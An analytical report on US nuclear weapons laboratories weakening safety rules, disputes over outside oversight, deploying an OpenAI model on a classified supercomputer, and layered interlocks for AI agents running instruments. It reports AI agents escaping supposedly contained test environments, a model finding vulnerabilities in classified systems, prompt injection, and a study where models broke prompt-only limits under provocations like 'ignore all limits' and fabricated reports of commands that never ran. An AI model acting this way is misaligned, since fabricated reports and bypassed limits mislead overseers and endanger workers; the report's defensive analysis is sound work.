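The department is rewriting its safety rules while it brings in AI. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told a conference in January 2026 that it is reviewing about 80 of its orders, under an effort called Project Velocity, to decide which requirements are necessary. Wilden reports in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key* that, according to the directors, many rules began as responses to particular incidents and later became politically and practically hard to remove. The directors want to replace duplicate reviews and custom rules with commercial construction standards, risk-based oversight and, where hazards permit, AI-enabled analysis.

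Mark Davis, the deputy director for operations at Los Alamos, added that overly cautious planning slows work and that staff fear their leaders won't support them if a reasonable risk goes wrong. The director, Thom Mason, called the pace of change "breathtaking" and warned that reforms would last only if the laboratories performed better while protecting workers, the public, nuclear materials and secrets.

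They are right that delay has its own hazards, and that a rule that made sense after one accident can remain in force after the equipment involved is gone. But the rule may also be the only part of current practice that reflects the accident, so whoever removes it has to know why it was there. The clearest time saving in Wilden's account came from a building upgrade at Los Alamos, which widened the entrance to its plutonium facility from two access lanes to five and cut workers' waiting times by 60%.

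The department's process for making the changes is harder to defend. In a letter of 29 April 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained that the department had stopped using its established system for comments on draft directives. Both the department's safety experts and the Board had used that system to point out problems. In May the department added sunset clauses to several regulations, which make a rule expire unless officials act to keep it.

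In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ended the department's use of the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), according to *DOE kills decades-old radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026). ALARA rests on the idea that no dose of radiation is entirely safe, so it adds a duty to keep doses well below the dose limit where practical. Ending it could matter for AI planning tools, because a program set up to schedule work as fast as possible under a dose limit may let doses approach that limit unless someone programs it to keep them lower.

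The most drastic published cuts are to the orders for a pilot programme of experimental commercial reactors. The department rewrote those orders and gave them to ten companies before the public knew of them, according to Michigan Public (2026). The new orders also drop the ALARA principle, as OPB's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) describes. NPR counted 750 pages removed, about two-thirds of the original, in *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2026) argues in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* that vague standards replaced detailed requirements and left too much to the companies. A page count is a poor measure of safety, and these orders don't govern the weapons laboratories, but the secrecy is a bad precedent for the laboratories'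 own rules.

NNSA has gone further than shortening the rules for at least one weapons site. It approved permanent exemptions from safety basis requirements in Part 830 for a material access area and a planned staging facility at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The exemptions may be sound, since the areas may have other protections, but outsiders can't judge. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress on 10 July that NNSA had refused to give it the technical reviews behind the exemptions.

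State politicians have also objected. A bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature voted unanimously in September to send protest letters to Wright and President Trump. In the letters, the committee called the weaker safety requirements and the obstruction of outside oversight an "urgent threat", according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

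### Will faster work outrun review?

Tri-Valley CAREs, a citizens' group that monitors Livermore, argues most directly against adding AI to this system. It fears that AI will speed up safety reviews and work plans without anyone fully understanding conditions inside the buildings. A tool might rely on outdated records, misstate a requirement or sound more certain than it should. Workers could then get the wrong protective equipment, or permission for a job that should not go ahead.

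The group also worries that AI, by shortening the time between experiments, could create pressure to move more material and cut downtime beyond what maintenance, staffing and waste handling can support. Livermore said in July 2026 that it would lead 10 Genesis projects and join 19 others, but it did not disclose which facilities they would use or how much money each might receive. The group asks whether any of this work will require changes to a safety basis, a question the laboratory could answer without revealing any weapon secret.

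The group cites no accident or faulty AI analysis at Livermore, so its argument is a forecast. The arithmetic in the shielding example supports part of it, because reviewers who stay just as careful will still miss more hazards as the number of changes grows. Faster work could also reveal a hazard sooner or replace dangerous old equipment, and the group gives little attention to those benefits.

The department does not appear to have answered the group directly. Tri-Valley CAREs acknowledges that the department and Livermore accept the need for human oversight and careful validation, but it also wants written standards for when staff may not use AI, independent checks, a record of uncertainty, and accountability when an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong. The requests are reasonable, and a laboratory could meet most of them by adding a few fields to its change form to record which tool drafted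 the analysis, who checked it against the original sources, and whether that person used the same tool.

### Who checks from outside

Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to give the energy secretary independent advice. By law the secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary. It covers only the Energy Department's defence nuclear facilities, so biology laboratories and AI work with no bearing on such a facility fall outside its remit. It has no regulatory authority, as Weapons Complex Monitor notes, so it can't order a shutdown or fine a contractor. Its strongest power is to issue a formal recommendation that the secretary must publicly accept or reject.

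The Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum, which it lost in early 2025. By late October 2025 only Patricia Lee remained. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that with one member the Board could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. After a year without a quorum, it could offer only nonbinding advice, according to GAO findings reported in The Spokesman-Review. The department can leave a letter of advice unanswered, whereas if it rejected a recommendation, it had to do so publicly.

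It has done that repeatedly. In its July report, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board listed eight requests that the department had explicitly refused in six months, and described its access problems as the worst in its history. NNSA had shut the Board's staff out of a regular safety call with its sites and out of meetings on subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but do not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. It had also withdrawn or redacted reports and schedules from Nevada. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) shows that the dispute over the Nevada site was still unresolved in late November.

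NNSA has withheld some material from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as "pre-decisional", some as internal, and some as outside the Board's mission, though it has supplied slides from the safety call and redacted versions of some Nevada reports. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because officials need room to argue before they decide. A memorandum of 10 March 2026 goes further, claiming that the secretary can refuse access if the department decides that the Board lacks jurisdiction. That would let the department decide what its own inspector may see. The Board replies that the law lets the secretary refuse only individuals who lack a security clearance or don't need the access for their duties.

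The dispute has already stopped at least one review. The Board wanted to examine electrical testers at Pantex because stray electrical energy in a nuclear explosive can be very dangerous. NNSA supported two meetings, then paused its cooperation in March while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. By July the Board had been unable to complete the review. The same dispute could obstruct an inquiry into how AI had contributed to a safety analysis.

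The department has its own inspectors in the Office of Enterprise Assessments. They can enter sites and classified programmes more easily than outsiders can, and the department can penalise contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. But the inspectors work for the secretary who sets the production goals. In August 2025 the deputy secretary ordered a special 120-day study of the production of plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. The office finished its report, but by the end of April 2026 the department had not given it to the Board.

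NNSA's federal staff do the day-to-day checking. Their number fell from 1,991 in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12%*. The 2027 budget request for 1,992 people would restore the late-2024 level. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, NNSA sent most of these employees home while contractors continued nuclear operations. Lee (2026) later advised the department to keep enough federal safety staff on duty in any future shutdown.

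Money alone won't replace them quickly. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, the department lost 37% of its federal staff in a year. Some federal project directors there need up to ten years to qualify fully, according to another GAO study cited in Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*. Officials said the vacancies had not stopped any work, but that offers little reassurance because contractors can keep working with fewer people overseeing them.

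Britain gives an outside regulator more power over comparable work. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the two main sites of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds British warheads. Under a standard licence condition, the operator must classify each modification by its importance to safety, and the regulator can require its agreement before the most serious ones go ahead. The regulator can also prosecute. It regulates the safety of the sites but leaves warhead design to the defence ministry. In France, by contrast, a delegate who answers to ministers oversees the defence nuclear sites. In 2024 the British regulator and its American and Canadian civil counterparts published principles for AI in nuclear work, but these are guidance and don't bind weapons sites.

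## Admitting a commercial AI model to a classified network

Approval processes at nuclear facilities developed around buildings and equipment. But a commercial AI model is a set of files, and much of its safety depends on which network stores them, who can log in and where the model's outputs can be sent. The best-documented case is an OpenAI model on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, though officials have published only some of the details.

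### From the vendor to Venado

OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Sandia and Livermore.

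A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so AI companies guard them closely. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. The model was o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running on the classified network by 28 August.

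NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, writes in War on the Rocks that an industry team spent "the better part of a year" at Los Alamos loading its model onto Venado. Only about three months passed between the briefcases and the announcement, so he may be counting preparation since January or work that continued afterwards. Copying the files would take days at most. The rest of the time presumably went into making the software run on Venado's hardware, testing it and getting permission to operate it.

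That permission comes through the government's Risk Management Framework, a process for authorising computer systems, including classified ones. Ian Lee argues in *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* that the framework doesn't fit AI well. Lee works for ShorePoint, a technology vendor, and was writing up a 2026 conference panel on AI and classified data at the Energy Department's laboratories. The usual checklists don't properly cover prompt injection, in which a model treats text planted in a document as an instruction, or a model whose behaviour drifts as it is retrained. A laboratory can therefore complete the paperwork while the official who signs it has little idea what the system will do. How the reviewers of Venado's model handled this is not public.

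The licence terms don't appear to be public. They would determine whether the laboratory may inspect or retrain the model and how long the vendor must supply fixes. According to Ian Lee, the panel found no settled answer on who owns a model once it has been trained on classified data, because one body supplies the data, another supplies the computers and a third provides the money.

OpenAI promised that some of its researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety. This gives the laboratories expert help without a network link to the company, although the reviewers work for the model's supplier.

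### Guardrails, accounts and logs

Williams says the model's built-in "guardrails" are specially configured for national security work. Guardrails are the training and filters that make a public chatbot refuse dangerous requests. A company cannot tell whether a stranger asking about explosives is a mining engineer or a bomber, so it refuses some questions from everyone. At a weapons laboratory, the same refusals would block people whose job is to answer those questions. The exact changes are not public, and they may have tightened some limits and loosened others.

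Once a model answers questions that its public version would refuse, the main barrier to misuse is control over who can reach the model and its answers. Someone who steals a laboratory account may get answers that a stolen public account would not provide. If the new configuration is in the weights rather than in a separate filter, a stolen copy of the weights would also be more dangerous than a copy of the public model.

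A model that answers freely can help a weapon designer work in five other specialities, which used to require five colleagues who might have asked why. Within the designer's own speciality, removing the model's refusals takes away little protection, because refusals sometimes fail and a designer with a clearance can already read the secret documents.

At Livermore, the models staff may use depend on the sensitivity of the data. Staff may use vendors' frontier models only for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Westlund, *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*, 2026). For classified work, they can use open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, on the laboratory's own machines.

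Westlund also describes Wormhole, a login system that lets people reach their applications across network boundaries. Users sign in with more than one proof of identity, and Wormhole passes their credentials to the application. They can also create tokens that let a program log in for them. A single login is easier to manage than several, but a flaw in it could expose several systems at once (a common-cause failure). A program using someone's token may also have that person's rights, so the log has to record whether the person or the program made each request.

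A useful log would also record the question, the documents the model used, the answer and the model version. If a version later proved faulty, the laboratory could find every analysis that had relied on it. But the log would hold secrets from every user's work in one place, so it would need at least as much protection as the documents. Public accounts of Venado don't describe its logs.

### What an air gap stops

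Williams describes the classified machines as air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks. Venado is still connected to other computers within a classified network that reaches from New Mexico to California. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories use its model, from their desktop computers according to Vox.

| Threat | Effect of the air gap | What else the laboratory needs |
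|---|---|---|
| An attacker on the internet | Blocks the direct route | Tests that no forgotten connection exists |
| A model or vendor sending data out | Blocks the direct route | The same tests |
| An insider who copies or misuses answers | None | Limited access, logs and checks on staff |
| Infected removable media | None, and updates depend on such media | Scanning, and few people with permission to carry it |
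| Software or weights altered before delivery | Makes them harder to control from outside | Checks on suppliers and files |
| A wrong answer | None | Independent checks of the work |

Insider risk grows with the number of accounts. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models. If that many people had accounts on the classified network and one in 5,000 were willing to leak, the network would have about three potential leakers.

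Attackers can also avoid the closed network. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to less protected places around it, such as the areas where staff prepare data, shared cloud tools and partner companies. Model weights are valuable targets in themselves. CSIS adds that a spy who only wants a company's AI secrets might appear to be scouting nuclear systems. The prospect of a harsh response may deter some intruders, but it also makes such a misunderstanding more dangerous.

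Some classified systems may have weak defences behind the air gap. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during a test that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. The official cautioned that this did not mean the model could exploit the vulnerabilities in that time. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, also reports Senator Mark Warner's much stronger claim that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Warner attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment. We can't infer anything specific about Venado from the test, but it is a good reason not to treat the air gap as the only layer of defence.

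*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) is about a problem that arose in 2026, when AI agents under test reached real outside systems from environments that people believed were contained. A laboratory therefore has to test its network's isolation, because a network diagram shows only the intended design. The testers should be independent of the people who built the network and should start with the same access as the model. They need to repeat the test whenever the model, its tools or the network changes.

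### Checking software before anyone relies on it

Weapons engineers worried about tampered software long before they used AI models. Los Alamos has a Nuclear Weapons Cyber Assurance Laboratory, which examines engineering programs and the technology in manufacturing equipment for vulnerabilities. *Protecting knowledge* (Gibson and Lunn, 2026) describes how it works with a team that looks for sabotage from the earliest design to a weapon's retirement. That team monitors for tampering, works with vendors, warehouses and transport companies, and continually evaluates computer systems. The laboratory also trains machine operators and inspectors to notice anomalies.

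Rich Taylor, who leads the group responsible for secure networks, warns that even subtle manipulation could spoil a design, lower production quality or disrupt a test. Suppose someone altered a measuring program so that it reported every part as slightly closer to its target size than it was. The machines would run normally, and inspectors would unknowingly approve bad parts. An air gap would not help if the program had been altered before it reached the network. Measuring a few parts with an independent instrument would probably expose the fault.

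A model's weights are harder to inspect than an ordinary program. Engineers can read a program's source code if the vendor shares it, but weights are billions of numbers with no readable instructions. A laboratory can check that nobody changed the files in transit by comparing their digital fingerprint with the vendor's, but this wouldn't reveal tampering at the vendor or bad material slipped into the training data. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the Cyber Assurance Laboratory examined the OpenAI model. Examining any model that helps with design or manufacturing would be an obvious job for that laboratory.

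### Facts that are more secret together

To read classified information, a person needs both a security clearance at the right level and a "need-to-know", a work-related reason to see that particular information. Laboratories divide secrets into compartments to limit how much one careless or disloyal person can give away.

AI can bring together facts that are meant to be kept apart. Suppose one document gives the date of a sensitive shipment, another the route and a third the number of guards. A planner, a driver and a security officer each need only one of them. Anyone with all three could plan an ambush, so the combination is more sensitive than any single document. This is called the aggregation problem. It is older than AI, but a clerk working with paper files had to look for the three documents, whereas an AI system may combine them in answer to an innocent question.

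Classified information is hardest to protect when a model has been trained on it. ACX Technologies (2026), a vendor and not a neutral source, says that no mechanism can isolate secret from top secret material inside a model's weights. The claim is consistent with how training works, since every document adjusts the same weights. Models can also repeat passages from their training text.

The laboratories are nevertheless moving towards such training. Los Alamos National Laboratory wants to use its experimental data, including unique weapons test data, to build frontier-class models. Si Hammond, an NNSA programme director, says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that the agency will need to train and consistently retrain models on its classified data. A practical reason is that commercial models often answer questions about NNSA's specialised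 work badly.

Separate models are the cleanest remedy, because a model trained on only one compartment can't reveal another. But many people work across several compartments, and ten compartments can form 1,023 combinations. Even if only 50 of those were in use, the laboratory would have to train, test and update 50 models. A copy of a large open-weight model takes up about 130 gigabytes, according to Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, but storage is a minor expense compared with staff time. Each model would also learn from less data and miss connections that might matter for safety.

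The three weapons laboratories have built a prototype that takes the opposite approach. In federated learning, each laboratory trains a copy of the same model on its own data and shares only the weights. Software averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back for another round. For a comparison, Carlson's team split about two billion tokens, or word fragments, of public research papers among the laboratories. Training a mid-sized model on all the papers in one place took 45 hours. Training on Sandia's third alone took 15 hours, which is close to the ideal time for three sites working at once. The federated version took 28 hours over eight rounds. Exchanging weights and waiting in computer queues probably account for much of the extra 13 hours.

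Federated learning usefully keeps each laboratory's files on site, but it doesn't solve the aggregation problem. The finished model has learned from all three collections, so any user might receive an answer that draws on all of them. The model would be safe only for people with a need-to-know for everything it was trained on.

**Filtering by user rights** keeps secrets out of the model's weights. When someone asks a question, the model searches for documents and receives only those that the person may read. Los Alamos's Terrier works roughly this way on the classified network. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) reports that Terrier's chatbot searches more than two million documents and answers from the relevant ones. *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI* (Ham, 2026) explains that Terrier links each document to the groups with a need to know when the document enters the system.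 In March 2026, Ham expected Terrier to be connected to Venado soon.

Labelling the documents takes the most work. Terrier's manager, Tiffany Clendenin, told Bartman that one person would need around 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's eight decades of documents. Language models now extract keywords and write summaries, which experts can review. A wrong access label is more serious than a wrong keyword because it lets the wrong people see a document instead of just making it harder to find. If one access label in 1,000 were wrong, 2,000 of Terrier's two million documents would have the wrong readers. Ian Lee reports that classified archives contain material with inconsistent, outdated or missing labels, and that the laboratories interpret classification rules differently. A standard format can attach access rules to each file, but somebody still has to decide those rules.

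Filtering also checks documents one at a time, so a person allowed to read all three shipping documents will get all three, and the model will combine them. Nobody can mark the dangerous combinations in advance, because two million documents make about two trillion pairs.

**Reviewing the outputs** can catch some of those combinations. Los Alamos already has staff trained as classifiers, who decide how secret a document is. But if 1,000 people each received 20 answers a day, and each answer took two minutes to check, the laboratory would need more than 80 full-time reviewers. Software could sort the answers first, but it would have to learn from reliable examples, which are scarce because of the state of the archives.

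For most work, filtered search looks like the best compromise, with human review when an answer leaves the user's group or the classified network. Training a model on several compartments at once should be an exception, for a small team whose members all have a need-to-know for every compartment.

### The price of isolation

A model ages while it is being installed on a classified machine. If installation takes nine months and the laboratory replaces the model once a year, staff will always use a model that is between nine and 21 months old. A second installation should be faster than the first, but each new model must still be delivered, tested and approved to run.

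Patches are slow for the same reason. An office computer can download a fix overnight, but on an isolated network somebody has to carry it in, scan it and test it. This is a burden because AI software changes so often, and the laboratory has to choose between keeping an old version with known bugs and installing a new one with unknown bugs. Carlson found it hard to keep a working version of his team's open-source training program because its developers kept changing it.

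FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that in 2026 NNSA authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services. Williams argues that cloud services keep pace with industry, while isolated projects fall behind. But a fault or a bad update in a shared service can reach many users at once, whereas a local installation confines the damage to one system.

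Venado's move to the classified network also cut off a number of open scientific projects, according to Vox, which expected two replacement machines, Mission and Vision, in the summer of 2026. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) gives later dates for full deployment, 2027 for Mission and 2028 for Vision.

The directors of Livermore and Los Alamos complained about these limits at an OpenAI event, *Building the Future of AI* (2026). Kim Budil of Livermore said that her laboratory buys smart machines and then removes the parts "that talk", so staff sometimes can't get the data off them. Thom Mason of Los Alamos spoke of "tremendous bureaucratic impediments" from classification. They were speaking to a friendly audience with an interest in selling them more AI, but Budil's complaint about the machines is specific and believable. If staff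 have to copy results by hand, they lose time and make mistakes. A one-way link out of the machine would give them the data without letting an AI agent send the machine commands.

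## Building interlocks that do not depend on the AI

A one-way link doesn't help when the agent's job is to run the machine. The closed loops planned for the Genesis Mission need agents that can move a motor or open a valve, so something other than the agent has to stop a wrong action.

The fullest public advice on building such interlocks comes from the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It is a synchrotron, a machine in which electrons circle at nearly the speed of light and give off intense X-rays. Scientists use the X-rays at experimental stations called beamlines, where AI agents already operate some of the instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) advises facilities to treat an agent as a fallible operator and never as the safety controller. A model may misread or misapply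 its instructions, so a rule in its prompt doesn't count as a safety boundary. Every command has to pass through controls that work the same way whatever the model does.

Argonne's beamlines do open science, where a mistake is more likely to ruin a detector or waste a day's work than to release plutonium. The weapons laboratories don't appear to have published a comparable account of their own instruments. Not every open laboratory wants agents at the controls. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, plans to treat everything a language model produces as a suggestion for people to check, according to *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026). The paper recommends using models as supporting tools and advises against relying on them as autonomous agents.

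### The path of one command

Suppose an agent asks to move a sample 80 millimetres towards a detector, but the sample will hit the detector if it moves more than 50 millimetres. (The numbers are invented.) The design that Du and colleagues recommend can block the request at five levels.

| Level | What it can refuse | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, the program that runs the model and passes on its requests | Any step that needs a person's approval | A bad step that a person approves without looking |
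| Tool code, the operations on offer to the agent | Operations not on the list, and values outside set limits | Commands that reach the instrument by another route |
| Control software, which connects computers to devices | Changes to any device that staff have not opened to the agent | A permitted change at the wrong moment |
| Firmware, the program inside the motor's own controller | Travel, speed or acceleration beyond built-in limits | A move within limits that somebody set wrongly |
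| Hardware, such as limit switches and shutters | Motion or radiation in a forbidden physical state | Any hazard for which nobody fitted a device |

The tool code should reject the 80-millimetre move before anything else happens. It can also prevent many errors by leaving fewer choices to the agent. For example, an image-taking tool can accept a location and a step size, while fixed code moves the motors, opens the shutter and reads the detector in the right order.

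But many agents can write and run programs, and a program might bypass the tool and contact the motor directly. Du and colleagues therefore favour a gateway in the control software, between the agent's computer and the devices. It lets the agent read a chosen set of channels and change only those its task requires. Changing the agent's code can't lift that restriction.

The firmware and hardware below the gateway can work the same way whether or not an AI system is in use. Radiation protection also belongs at this level. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform, being tested at a synchrotron in California, in which an agent can run experiments and even redesign the control screens. Independent hardware still controls radiation and access to the enclosures. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*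 (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) warns that checking a command's values in software does not by itself make an instrument safe. The microscope in that paper also needs hardware interlocks on its beam, vacuum, stage and detector.

### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

An experiment at Argonne compared the two places where a laboratory might put its rules. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested an agent system that mainly analyses X-ray data but can also move motors. They wrote 50 scenarios to provoke dangerous commands, using, for example, a target beyond the end of the motor's travel or an instruction to ignore all limits. They ran each scenario with four commercial models, for 200 trials in all.

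When the safety rules were only in the prompt, 15 trials ended in a dangerous command. Nine of these commands were very large single moves, and four were moves to out-of-range targets. All four models produced dangerous commands. When the team put the rules into the tool code, as five checks before any motor command, no dangerous command got through.

The zero result mostly confirms that the code ran as written, since a fixed check rejects the same bad number every time. It doesn't show that the five checks cover every hazard, and the motors were simulated. The 15 failures are more informative, although each scenario was run only once. Models with clear written rules broke them in 7.5% of trials designed to provoke violations, which is far too often for any control that protects people.

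Tripathi and colleagues also found a failure that no limit switch would catch. When they asked leading models to compare two calibrations, the models sometimes wrote a complete report, with results and file sizes, for commands that had never run. A network gateway can drop a model's command without reporting the loss, and the model may then describe the expected result. The team's software now withholds an answer if the model tried to use a tool and no tool ran. It makes the model try again and, after repeated failures, reports that nothing ran.

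Some interlocks depend on a report that an earlier step is complete. If a valve has to be shut before a furnace can start, the furnace's interlock should read a sensor on the valve rather than rely on an AI agent's statement or log entry that the valve is shut.

### A common lock

Limits on individual commands don't prevent two acceptable commands from conflicting. An agent might drive a detector forward while a scientist at another screen moves the sample into its path, even though each move is within its limits.

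Du and colleagues propose a common lock that lets only its holder command the instrument. Any other agent, person at a control panel or script left running overnight has to wait or is refused. The lock records who holds it and what it covers. It should expire safely if the holder crashes, and an operator can revoke it at any time.

The lock needs to be as close to the hardware as possible. If it is inside the agent's own software, it can stop that agent from sending two commands at once, but it can't stop a second program from sending its own. Some Argonne beamlines put the lock one level down, in the Bluesky Queue Server, a program with a single slot for operations that change anything. An agent can read a temperature in the middle of a scan because reading doesn't use the slot. If it tries to move a motor, the server rejects the command until the scan ends.

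Du and colleagues state that even this lock has gaps. The server can't detect a command that reaches the motor by another route, or an operator moving the motor by hand. The software that connects agents to the server also does not require approval for commands, because its designers left approval to the harness. If a laboratory connects a harness without an approval step, the agent will move hardware with no human review.

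Argonne has no such queue for the accelerator that supplies all its beamlines. It has one control system with a few million channels, and no way yet to resolve conflicts when two agents try to use the same part of it. Staff keep most of the agents' work read-only and check any change against a list of permitted channels and limits. Du and colleagues say this has been enough so far, but won't be if agents gain more freedom and more of them run at once.

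### An agent on a storage ring

Another synchrotron, the Advanced Light Source at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has gone further by using an agent on its accelerator's storage ring, where the electrons circulate. Any interruption to the beam means at least half an hour of lost time and affects more than 40 beamlines.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in detail. A user asked an AI agent in ordinary English to test the ring's insertion devices, which are rows of magnets with an adjustable gap. The agent had to look up the range of gaps over the past three days, move each device through that range and back in 30 steps, and measure the size of the electron beam at each step. It found the right control channels, wrote the scripts, ran the test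 and plotted the results. As the physicists expected, the measurements showed no significant difference in beam size between the two directions of movement.

The agent must produce a complete plan before it uses any tool. Its code runs in an isolated software environment, where it can only read data unless it has permission to make changes. At Berkeley, an operator must approve all such changes. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), the paper on the underlying software, describes human oversight of plans as optional, so the approval step is a setting that staff chose and could later relax. A single approval can also cover many changes, since approving the script for this test means approving about 60 moves for every device.

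The agent cut preparation from several hours of programming to a few minutes, which Hellert and colleagues describe as a roughly hundredfold reduction. The measurement still took about an hour. If preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would go from six hours to just over one, making it nearly six times faster. The hundredfold figure is an estimate for a single task, without a timed comparison between the agent and an expert.

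They also say that the system strictly upheld the operators' normal safety constraints. The successful test supports this for one experiment. They don't report trying to make the agent break those constraints, or how many commands the safeguards refused. At Argonne, the same software mostly runs measurement routines that people have already written and checked. This is less flexible, but it seems better for routine work because reviewers don't have to inspect a new program each time.

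### Recipes for an X-ray mirror

A university laboratory in China let an agent control a process that deposits material and can't take it back. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, asked it to make mirrors from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent wrote recipes in the coating machine's own language and submitted them to the control software, which enforced the limits through five mechanisms:

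1. The agent's connection doesn't start at all unless the software has a licence for it.
2. The agent's digital key gives it one of three levels of access: reading, running recipes or commanding devices directly.
3. The installation has its own ceiling, which overrides any key with more access.
4. The software checks every command against the key's level when the command arrives.
5. The machine's interlocks apply to the agent's commands exactly as they apply to commands from the operators' panels.

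The first four control who may request what, and only the fifth checks the state of the machine. All five run inside the same control application, so a flaw in it could disable several at once, and they count as far fewer than five layers. A separate controller that runs the vacuum system is a better example of independence, because the workstation can read the vacuum's state but can't control it.

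The mirrors are the best-measured result of any deployment described here. Penkov and colleagues decided in advance that a mirror would pass if its average layer-pair thickness was within 3% of the target. The layer pairs in the first two mirrors were about 20% too thick, because carbon was building up 30% faster than the laboratory had recorded. After the agent received those measurements, it corrected the recipe, and the next two mirrors were 2.26% and 0.79% off target.

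Penkov and colleagues say that nobody deliberately tried to break the safety layer, and they don't claim it would resist a determined attempt. They contrast it with a system for controlling trapped ions, whose developers ran 1,932 attack scripts against their own filter and found that one stage of it could be evaded. The lead author owns the company that sells the coating machine's control software. He disclosed this, and the paper lists the product's faults at length, but an outside test would still be stronger evidence.

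One small incident supports the fallible-operator rule. An operator had left the control software in local mode, which blocks remote commands, so the software rejected three uploads. The agent had instructions to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether remote mode had come back. It did no damage, because the software's block did not depend on the agent following its instructions.

### Limits a machine can check

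*Safe-SDL* (2026), by mostly Chinese researchers, proposes a more ambitious kind of interlock for "self-driving" laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. It starts by turning safety rules into inequalities. The state of the laboratory is a list of numbers, such as temperatures, pressures and positions. A rule such as "pressure must not exceed 5 bar" becomes "pressure minus 5 must not exceed zero". A state is within the operating domain only if it satisfies every rule.

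A fixed limit can act too late, since a reactor that is heating quickly may overshoot before the heater cools. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep this quantity from falling too fast, and the allowed rate of fall shrinks as the edge gets closer.

For example, if a reactor has a limit of 80°C, the barrier function can be 80 minus the temperature. A simple version of the rule lets the temperature rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining margin. At 60°C the margin is 20 degrees, so the reactor may warm by 2 degrees a minute. At 79°C it may warm by only 0.1. If the agent requests 5 degrees a minute at 60°C, the controller trims the request to 2, the nearest value that satisfies the rule, rather than rejecting it.

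This works only if the controller has a good model of the reactor and enough cooling power. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no available command satisfies the rule. *Safe-SDL* therefore also puts each operation through a sequence borrowed from databases. The software logs the request, locks the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, and only then runs the operation and confirms the outcome.

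In the main example in *Safe-SDL*, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The software rejects the plan because a simulation predicts a spike to 300°C, and the planner then proposes adding the catalyst slowly over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but leaves empirical results from deployments to a later version, so for now the system is a proposal supported by plausible mathematics.

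The comparison with a database also fails if something goes wrong partway. A bank's computer can cancel a half-finished transfer and restore both accounts, but a laboratory can't unmix two chemicals. The proposal provides for "rollback" after a failure, which won't be possible for many physical operations.

### Strong links and weak links

Nuclear weapon engineers had to solve a harder version of this problem long before language models existed. A warhead must not detonate in a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike, when its electronics may be damaged and nobody may be near enough to help. Official public descriptions of American warheads explain the solution with three principles.

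**Isolation** means putting a barrier between the parts that can set off a nuclear detonation and any stray source of energy. The weapon must still work when the President orders its use, so the barrier needs a gate. This gate is called a strong link, a tough switch that blocks energy in accidents up to a very severe level.

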